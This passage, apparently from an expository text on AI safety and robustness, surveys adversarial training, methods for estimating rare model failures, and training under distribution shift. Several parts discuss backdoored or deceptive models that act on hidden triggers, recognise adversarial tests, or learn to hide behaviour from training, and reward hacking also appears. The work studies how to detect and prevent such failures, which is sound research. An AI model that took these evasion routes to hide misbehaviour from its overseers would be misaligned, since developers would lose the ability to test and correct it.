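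This moves the difficulty to the overseer, who cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write down and so has to predict what it would do by examining its internals. Hubinger concluded that everything depends on such transparency, and above all on whether a good model can be understood well enough to prove its good behaviour. Christiano had a reason to hope that transparency would be enough for malign failures. Gradient descent makes a model competent only at computations that run during training, so a competent failure must use computations that already run on training inputs and could be visible there.

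Training against the overseer's verdict might remove only the failures that the overseer can understand, as a reader of Hubinger's essay objected. Hubinger replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, while the problem is still ordinary overfitting. Christiano was more cautious. He thought developers should treat a potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and rework the whole project instead of training the failure away, unless they had great faith in their methods.

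Latent adversarial training is a practical descendant of the idea. It splits the network into an early part $h$ and a late part $g$, and lets the adversary disturb the activations that pass between them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The adversary doesn't have to write the input that would cause the disturbance. If an input containing the factors of RSA-2048 would shift the activations by less than $\varepsilon$, the training covers that shift without anyone having to know the factors. The method can miss a trigger that shifts the activations by more than $\varepsilon$, but a large $\varepsilon$ wastes the model's capacity on internal states that no real input produces.

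Early results for latent adversarial training are encouraging. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained language models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared, and found that adversarial training on ordinary prompts could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. Later that year, Stephen Casper reported in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* that latent adversarial training removed such behaviour fairly successfully without knowledge of the trigger. It also outperformed R2D2, a defence that trains on adversarial prompts, with 35 to 750 times less compute, depending on how the compute is counted. However, researchers had planted the hidden behaviour in these tests, so they knew what to check for. They would not know this for a model that had acquired hidden aims by itself.

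Rohin Shah's objection to adversarial training applies here too. The adversary has to find every way a system could fail, because any failure it misses could occur in deployment. Shah thought an adversary with enough information about the model could plausibly do this, but that it would be very hard to know that it had. Christiano illustrated the problem by supposing that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would then uncover about 24 failures, and a million years only 20 more. If situations arise in deployment a million times faster than the developers can test them, those 20 will turn up within a year of use. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that a deceptive model might recognise adversarial tests almost perfectly. It would still occasionally fail to recognise one, but if this is rare enough, no feasible search will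 find an input that distinguishes it from a harmless model.

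## Failures too rare to appear in samples

Random testing, unlike an adversarial search, lets an engineer estimate how often a model will fail. The engineer runs the model on inputs from the distribution it will meet in use and counts the failures. When failures are rare, this takes many tests.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial. It passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the largest value that would still give a clean record 5% of the time:

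$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 in a million, or about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The model may be much safer than that, but the tests cannot show it. A model that fails on average once in a million uses has a 37% chance of passing all million tests, compared with 100% for a perfect model. To bring the upper bound on expected failures below one, the engineer needs about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses.

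The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones and that the model cannot tell tests from use.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. This is clearly right for deaths, since 10 million miles without one would only show that the rate is below about 27 times the human rate. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million miles without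 one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

These figures assume that the cars cause no deaths during the test. If they do, the developer has to estimate a death rate, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed. Getting within 20% of the true rate takes $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car takes even longer to measure. Cars in commercial service collect miles faster than a test fleet does, but the developer then gets the evidence after deciding to release them.

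### Putting a price on catastrophe

An engineer can assign a terrible decision a loss so large that many good decisions don't outweigh it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company that considers one crash worse than losing 100 million faultless miles. If a faultless mile is worth 1 and a crash has a loss of $L = 10^8$, a car that crashes with probability $p$ per mile has an expected crash loss of $pL$ per mile. At $p = 10^{-7}$ this loss is 10, so the car does far more harm than good. At $p = 10^{-9}$ it is 0.1, and the car is worth having. This comparison needs no worst-case criterion, and if the company has chosen $L$ well, expected loss is the right thing to minimise.

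The sample mean, however, is a very poor estimate of that expected loss. Suppose the company tests the first car for a million miles. The car has about a 90% chance of never crashing, in which case its measured crash cost is zero. Otherwise the measured cost is at least $10^8/10^6 = 100$ per mile. These outcomes average to the correct value of 10, but no single test gives a result near it.

Training has the same problem, since the gradient is computed from sampled losses. Until a crash occurs in the sample, the crash term contributes nothing to the gradient, and raising $L$ makes no difference. The first crash takes about $1/p$ draws on average, which is 10 million miles here. Training on ordinary roads may incidentally make crashes rarer, but the measured loss doesn't reflect that improvement. If the model learns from its first crash, the remaining kinds of crash are rarer and take longer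 to appear, with an average wait of a billion miles at $p = 10^{-9}$.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies people and AI systems that exchange messages until they roughly agree on the expected value of an objective. Each starts with its own beliefs about which of $D$ possible states the world is in, and learns about the others' beliefs by drawing samples. If two sets of beliefs differ by only a small amount $\nu$, a sample reveals the difference with a probability of order $\nu$, so the parties may need about $1/\nu$ samples before they send the first message. Nayebi constructs a "needle in a haystack" case in which $\nu$ is of order $e^{-D}$, so the parties could need on the order of $e^{D}$ samples, which is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for just 50 states.

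Nayebi concludes from this that with large state spaces and finite samples, reward hacking is "globally inevitable". Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend. The theorem itself is narrower than that conclusion. It covers one family of sampling protocols, and the number of samples needed is exponential because the needle is so rare. If all 50 states were equally likely, it would take about 225 random draws on average to see every one. An unsampled state also leads to reward hacking only if the model behaves badly there. But many real tasks have far too many states to sample even if they are equally likely, which supports Nayebi's practical advice to concentrate oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

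### Testing where failures are likely

An engineer who knows roughly where failures occur can test there more often and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use, and let $Q(x)$ be its probability under a test distribution that favours dangerous inputs. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right].$$

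Suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-8}$, and sampling from $Q$ makes every failing input 100,000 times more likely. About one test in a thousand then fails, and the engineer weights each failure by $1/100{,}000$ to compensate. In 65,536 tests the engineer sees about 66 failures and estimates the rate at about $10^{-8}$. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tests would almost certainly have found no failures.

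To choose $Q$, the engineer needs information about failures that have not yet happened. Uesato and colleagues got this information from weaker versions of the same agent. They trained one agent to drive a simulated car and another to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and both failed often early in training. They recorded each starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's posture, along with the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$.

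To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions at random and kept each with a probability of about $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk. A condition with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of being tested. They then weighted the results to correct for this selection. Using the square root minimises the estimate's variance if $f$ is accurate. As long as $f$ is never zero, the estimate is right on average even if $f$ is inaccurate, though it may take many more tests to become precise.

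| Median agent, or test of one agent | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes to find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate risk within a factor of 3, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Episodes to estimate risk within a factor of 3, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median savings in searching for a failure were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The savings in estimating risk were smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. Random testing of the humanoid could take more episodes than training it, which took about 300,000. It was also little help in choosing between 50 agents saved at different stages of training, because 36 of them never failed in the tests and so could not be ranked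 against each other.

This relies on the finished agent failing in much the same way as the weaker ones. That is plausible for a humanoid losing its balance, but much less so for malign failures, because an early agent may lack the competence to carry out the plan that makes the later one dangerous. The predictor would then classify dangerous situations as safe, and the estimated failure rate would probably be too low.

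Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the problem in language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They took three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked one particular token highest as its next output, and chose tokens for which the failure rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times. Wu and Hilton ran it on $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) inputs to learn the true probabilities.

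Both of their importance-sampling methods use gradients to find tokens that push the model towards the target. The simpler one scores every possible token at each position and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, treating the positions as independent. It misses failures that depend on combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens match. The other method walks through the space of inputs, replacing one token at a time, and spends most of its time on inputs $x$ where the target's score $M_t(x)$ is high:

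$$Q(x) \propto P(x)\, e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. This method did better on the largest of the three models, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still has to find inputs that fail, but in principle we can estimate the probability of failure without finding any. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a cryptographic scrambling into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input does. Treating the output as 256 random bits gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$.

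Their method for doing something similar with a language model is a form of activation extrapolation. It uses the activations, the list of numbers inside the model from which the last layer computes its output:

1. Run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and record the activations.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and find the direction of the nearest point at which the model would output the target.
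3. Split each recorded activation into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count the share that would produce the target.

Suppose the target appears only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusual, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both are unusual on one input in 100 million, so this almost certainly never happens in the 65,536 runs. But the runs do contain six or seven unusual values of each. Pairing every value of $a$ with every value of $b$ gives 4.3 billion pairs with about 43 hits, which is the correct rate of $10^{-8}$. A sorting trick avoids checking the pairs one by one.

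The method's weak point is its assumption of independence, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If training has produced a model in which $a$ and $b$ are never unusual together, the true rate is zero but the estimate is still $10^{-8}$. When Wu and Hilton gave the method far more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, remaining less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

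They scored each estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The averages over the eight kinds of input were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
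| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would nearly always return zero. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the constant guess.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work. An estimate of zero would have had an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They devised a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance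 sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation overestimated their probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one rare event into a series of common ones. It starts with a population of artificial activations and measures how far the target's score falls below the highest other score. It discards the activations whose shortfall exceeds a threshold, replaces them with copies of the rest, and randomly perturbs the copies while keeping their shortfall within the threshold. It then lowers the threshold and repeats until the target has the highest score. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, 27 rounds give $2^{-27}$, or about 7 in a billion.

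When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation won because its errors were mostly overestimates, so a developer who fears catastrophe might well prefer it. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution instead of the model's real one, and this mismatch led to some severe underestimates on strings of hexadecimal digits.

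Every test in this line of work uses a small model, a single output token, and inputs whose tokens are independent. Real catastrophes would probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu describe recent work by Angell and colleagues that handles whole responses. Their method steers a model's activations to make harmful answers common and then reweights those answers, but it estimates the risk for one fixed prompt, not across prompts.

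### From a small test to a large deployment

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the bad behaviour. Even when no test has failed, an engineer can use these probabilities to see how close the worst prompts come to failing.

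The forecast extrapolates from the worst prompts to still worse ones:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. For a deployment with $n$ prompts, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score of the worst prompt to expect: $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

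Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the far tail approaches one of three standard shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, is linear on this scale. On such a line, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should elicit the behaviour about 2% of the time.

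Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment that sampled whole responses also gave accurate forecasts.

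They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in the whole deployment:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each succeed once in 100,000 attempts, it is 63%.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, but a real one can be millions of times its size. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to the next. Jones and colleagues also assumed that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which does not hold when an attacker adapts to the model.

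The method works best for behaviour that ranges gradually from rare to common. It gives no warning about a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, because the model's ten highest scores come from unrelated prompts, and a line fitted to them contains no information about the trigger.

### Reading the failure rate from the weights

Gabriel Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since made estimation without samples a research programme. In an essay for ARC, one of its researchers, speaking personally, describes the hoped-for result. Developers would watch a model during training and record each piece of structure as it formed in the weights. An estimator would use these records and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that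 estimate.

Training a model to lower an estimate of its failure probability would give gradient descent a signal even when no failures appear in the samples. Wu and Hilton point out that lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs. An estimate computed from the model's weights could be lowered without anyone having seen a failure. It would have to be very robust, however, because training would also reward changes to the model that only made the estimate too low.

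The programme depends on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network architecture and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles what has been examined.

The essay illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating an average. Each whole number up to $2^{30}$ is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 100 numbers are checked and 60 are +1 and 40 are −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, so its initial estimate is 0. Each check settles the value of only one number,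 so the 100 checks move the estimate to $20/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000002. The presumption could be wrong, but ARC expects that there would then be a reason for the failure, which a better estimator could take into account.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the programme's main result so far. Hilton is an author of both papers. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The team gave these networks random weights and estimated their average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

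For a single ReLU the calculation is exact. If its input follows the standard bell curve, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. Estimating this from 10,000 sampled inputs would give a typical error of 0.006. Deeper in the network the inputs no longer follow a bell curve, so the method tracks their cumulants: the means, the covariances between pairs of units, and higher-order terms that measure deviation from a bell curve and are zero for a perfect one. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking higher orders takes more compute and, in a wide enough network, gives a more accurate answer.

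With a network of width $n$, one run takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, and sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm is faster by a factor of $n$:

$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{cumulants: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

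The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

The team also tested rare events by estimating how often a unit in the last hidden layer exceeds a high threshold. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method was still accurate to within 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, and it outperformed every alternative tested down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million.

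In the final experiment, a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16 by gradient descent on the estimated loss, without any sampled inputs. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The loss contained no rare catastrophe, so it is still untested whether the method can fulfil its main hope, which is to teach a model to avoid a disaster it has never encountered.

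### The gap between random networks and real ones

The accuracy guarantees hold for random weights, but trained weights are not random. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network into a structured part, which training has selected, and a remainder that an estimator can treat as random. Nobody knows how to do this in general. ARC says in its essay that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Even for random networks, Wu and colleagues do not know whether any such method can match sampling as the number of layers grows, or in narrow networks when the required error becomes very small.

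Real inputs are another obstacle because, unlike a bell curve, the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot has no formula. ARC proposes to learn this distribution from samples and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. The essay argues that samples are more trustworthy for inputs because nothing has optimised the inputs to mislead developers, whereas training has optimised the model to look good to them and perhaps to fool them. If a sample shows that half of all users want help with homework, the developers can reasonably believe it. ARC has so far spent little time on this problem. It has also done little recent work on defining what the model should aim for, although an estimator needs a mathematical definition of catastrophe to calculate its probability.

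It may also be infeasible to work out what a network does from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an estimator that read them would have no advantage over sampling. ARC therefore wants to follow the whole of training and record the structure while it is still visible. A developer who receives only the finished weights from someone else could not do this.

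## When the training data cover the situations that matter

An engineer who cannot find a model's worst input can still measure its average loss on the training distribution. How well that average predicts the loss in use depends on how the inputs in use differ from those in training. If every kind of input the model will receive was reasonably common in training, a low average loss in training guarantees a low average loss in use.

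### What a shift can cost

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs and correct answers in training, and $Q$ the distribution in use. The density ratio $w(z) = Q(z)/P(z)$ is how many times more likely the pair $z = (x, y)$ is in use than in training. Suppose the ratio never exceeds $C$ and losses are never negative. Then

$$R_Q(\theta) = \sum_z w(z)\,P(z)\,\ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; C\sum_z P(z)\,\ell(\theta; z) = C\,R_P(\theta).$$

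Program A, the delivery robot's controller, has an average loss of 0.059. If the share of buildings with blocked corridors rises from 5% to 15%, such buildings become three times as likely, so $C = 3$ and the loss in use is at most $3 \times 0.059 = 0.177$. The actual loss is $0.02 + 0.78 \times 0.15 = 0.137$.

The bound holds for every shift of the permitted size, including one that an opponent chooses after studying the model. In the extreme case, the opponent puts all the weight on a single pair that has probability $p$ in training. Then $C = 1/p$, and the loss on that pair is at most $R_P/p$. For a pair that occurs once in a billion draws, the average loss would have to be below a billionth to rule out total failure. If the pair never occurs in training, there is no bound. This can happen even with a familiar input, because its correct answer may change. After an election, the correct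 answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may be one that never accompanied the question in the training data.

A few rare inputs can make $C$ enormous without mattering much. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on the mean square of the ratio instead of its maximum:

$$R_Q \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^2]} \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]\;R_P}.$$

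Suppose the frequency of one type of input rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the rest keep their relative frequencies. With an average loss of 0.01, the first bound is $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, which is useless. The mean square of the ratio is about 2, so the second bound is 0.14. The true loss is at most about 0.011.

The same reasoning limits how badly a model can treat a group of inputs. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the training distribution, its losses contribute $\pi_g R_{P_g}$ to the average, and the other groups cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore

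$$R_{P_g}(\theta) \le \frac{R_P(\theta)}{\pi_g}.$$

A model with an average error of 1% can have an error of $0.01/0.05 = 20\%$ on a group that makes up 5% of inputs, if it makes all its mistakes there. To guarantee an error of at most 1% on that group, the engineer needs an average error of at most 0.05%.

### When preparing for shifts changes nothing

For classifiers, distributionally robust optimisation can amount to average-case training, although it seems to offer more protection because it covers a whole set of distributions. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies the common version in which the set contains every distribution within a fixed f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the training distribution.

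The simplest case uses the density ratio. Let an adversary multiply the probability of any input by up to $C$, and let $e$ be the model's error rate in training. The adversary moves as much weight as possible onto the misclassified inputs, which raises the error rate to

$$\min(1,\ Ce).$$

The error rate the adversary can cause depends only on how many mistakes the model makes, not on where it makes them. Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error rate, as long as the adversary cannot raise the error to 1. Hu and colleagues proved this equivalence for f-divergences in general.

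Engineers train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the error rate has no useful gradient. With this substitute, training against the adversary amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which penalises bad mistakes more heavily. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier still gives the best answers for the training distribution, at least on inputs to which the adversary gives any weight. With limited data, the steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. These results do not carry over to models that predict quantities, where the size of each error matters and a steeper loss may make the model more robust.

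The adversary in this theorem has too much freedom because it can reweight individual inputs. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of 1%, but one makes all its mistakes in a group that makes up 5% of the data, while the other makes them evenly across groups. The theorem's adversary can raise both error rates by the same amount. An adversary that can only change the shares of whole groups can raise the first classifier's error rate to 20%, but cannot raise the second's above 1%. Robust training therefore helps only if the engineer knows something about how the distribution will shift.

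Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, proved that every local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of the average loss on some reweighted mixture of the groups. At such a minimum, no small change to the parameters can lower the loss of all the groups with the highest loss at once, since that would lower the worst-group loss. Some weighted average of those groups' gradients is therefore zero, and its weights are the groups' shares of the mixture.

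Słowik and Bottou also proved a converse. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the average loss on any mixture, it is also a local minimum of the largest group loss after a calibration constant is subtracted from each group's loss. The constant is the group's loss at $\theta^*$, so every adjusted loss is zero there. A nearby model with a lower maximum would have a lower loss on every group and therefore on the mixture, which is impossible because $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. Choosing a training mixture therefore also determines how much loss to accept in each group.

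For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, robust training and training on a weighted mixture can reproduce each other's results. For neural networks, the robust solution may be a maximum of the weighted average loss instead of a minimum. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points, where the robust solution has a largest loss of 0.6 but every reweighting gives a largest loss of 1. Słowik and Bottou reply that the efficient algorithms for robust training would also miss such a solution, and that this situation is rare in large networks. In practice, they see no substantial difference between running one of these algorithms and training on a well-chosen mixture. But Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding the right weights for the mixture is as hard as solving the robust problem.

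Słowik and Bottou illustrate the trade-off with a linear classifier. Average-case training got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while robust training got 83% and 82%. The minority gained 24 points and the majority lost 14, so overall accuracy falls wherever the majority makes up more than about 63% of inputs. The trade-off can be worse if one group's photographs are blurry, since robust training will worsen performance on every other group for tiny gains on that one. They therefore suggest first training a separate model on each group and using its loss as that group's calibration constant. Robust training then minimises the largest regret relative to these specialist models. If even a specialist does unacceptably badly, robust training will not help, and the engineer needs better data or a better model.

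If a single model can reach zero loss on every group, it minimises the loss on every mixture of groups, so there is no trade-off between average and worst-case loss. Large networks often reach zero loss on every group in their training data, but not on new inputs.

### Experiments with rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing birds from photographs on new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land. At an average error of 2.7%, the group bound allows a classifier to get all of these images wrong. To guarantee 90% accuracy on them, the average error would have to be below about 0.12%.

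They compared average-case training with worst-group training on Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, using different methods to stop the network from fitting its training data perfectly. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new images.

| Dataset and settings | Average-case training: average | Worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
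| Waterbirds, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Celebrities, strong penalty on large weights | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

The penalty and early stopping are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Regularisation made worst-group training better and average-case training worse. A network that cannot fit everything must make some mistakes, and its average error is lowest if they fall in the rarest group. With the strong penalty, average-case training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training.

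Accuracy on new images also falls more for small groups. When the penalised Waterbirds model was trained with worst-group training, its accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $K/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $K$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

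Much of this improvement is possible without a robust objective. In the same paper, drawing training examples from every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on the celebrity photographs, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for a tuned version of worst-group training. In 2021 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, which left 224 images on Waterbirds, and then minimised average loss. Worst-group accuracy was about 89% on Waterbirds and 86% on the celebrity photographs. So few images can be enough because the network was already trained on a much larger collection of photographs. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing between finished models than for training them.

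Balancing works less well on MultiNLI, a language task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", so the smallest group consists of sentences that follow but contain such a word. Equal sampling evidently gave the groups the wrong weights for this task, because Sagawa and colleagues got only 64.8% of the worst group right with it, compared with 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with worst-group training.

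Polina Kirichenko and colleagues asked in 2022 whether ordinary training fails to learn the right features or only gives them the wrong weight. They trained networks on average loss, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a small balanced set of held-out images. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds and from about 47% to 88% on the celebrity images. The networks had already learned to recognise the birds but relied too much on the background. But part of the gain comes from better coverage, since the held-out Waterbirds images include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains.

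Ordinary training also does about as well as specialised methods when the test images come from a new source. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared them on seven image collections. For one collection, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. When every method had the same tuning budget, none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Many published gains had apparently come from more careful tuning.

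Later work has confirmed that balancing helps, but the benefit depends on how it is done. Tyler LaBonte and colleagues found in 2024 that if engineers balance classes by repeating or upweighting examples, the gain for the worst group can vanish as training continues. We would expect this once a network fits every example, because the weights then multiply losses already close to zero. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group, but only when combined with suitable balancing.

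### How accuracy carries over to new data

The density-ratio bound often gives no guarantee for a new dataset, yet models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to roughly 1.1 points on the new one. Two years later John Miller and colleagues found the same pattern across many datasets and types of model. When models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, on a suitable scale, the points lie close to a straight line.

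An engineer can use the line to choose between models by their average-case accuracy even when the data will shift, but this does not make the chosen model accurate on the new data. Models have risen well above the line mostly by training on broader data. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, loses much less accuracy on new datasets than ordinary ImageNet classifiers do. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues found that this was mainly due to the diversity of its training images, and that the training objective and the use of captions contributed little.

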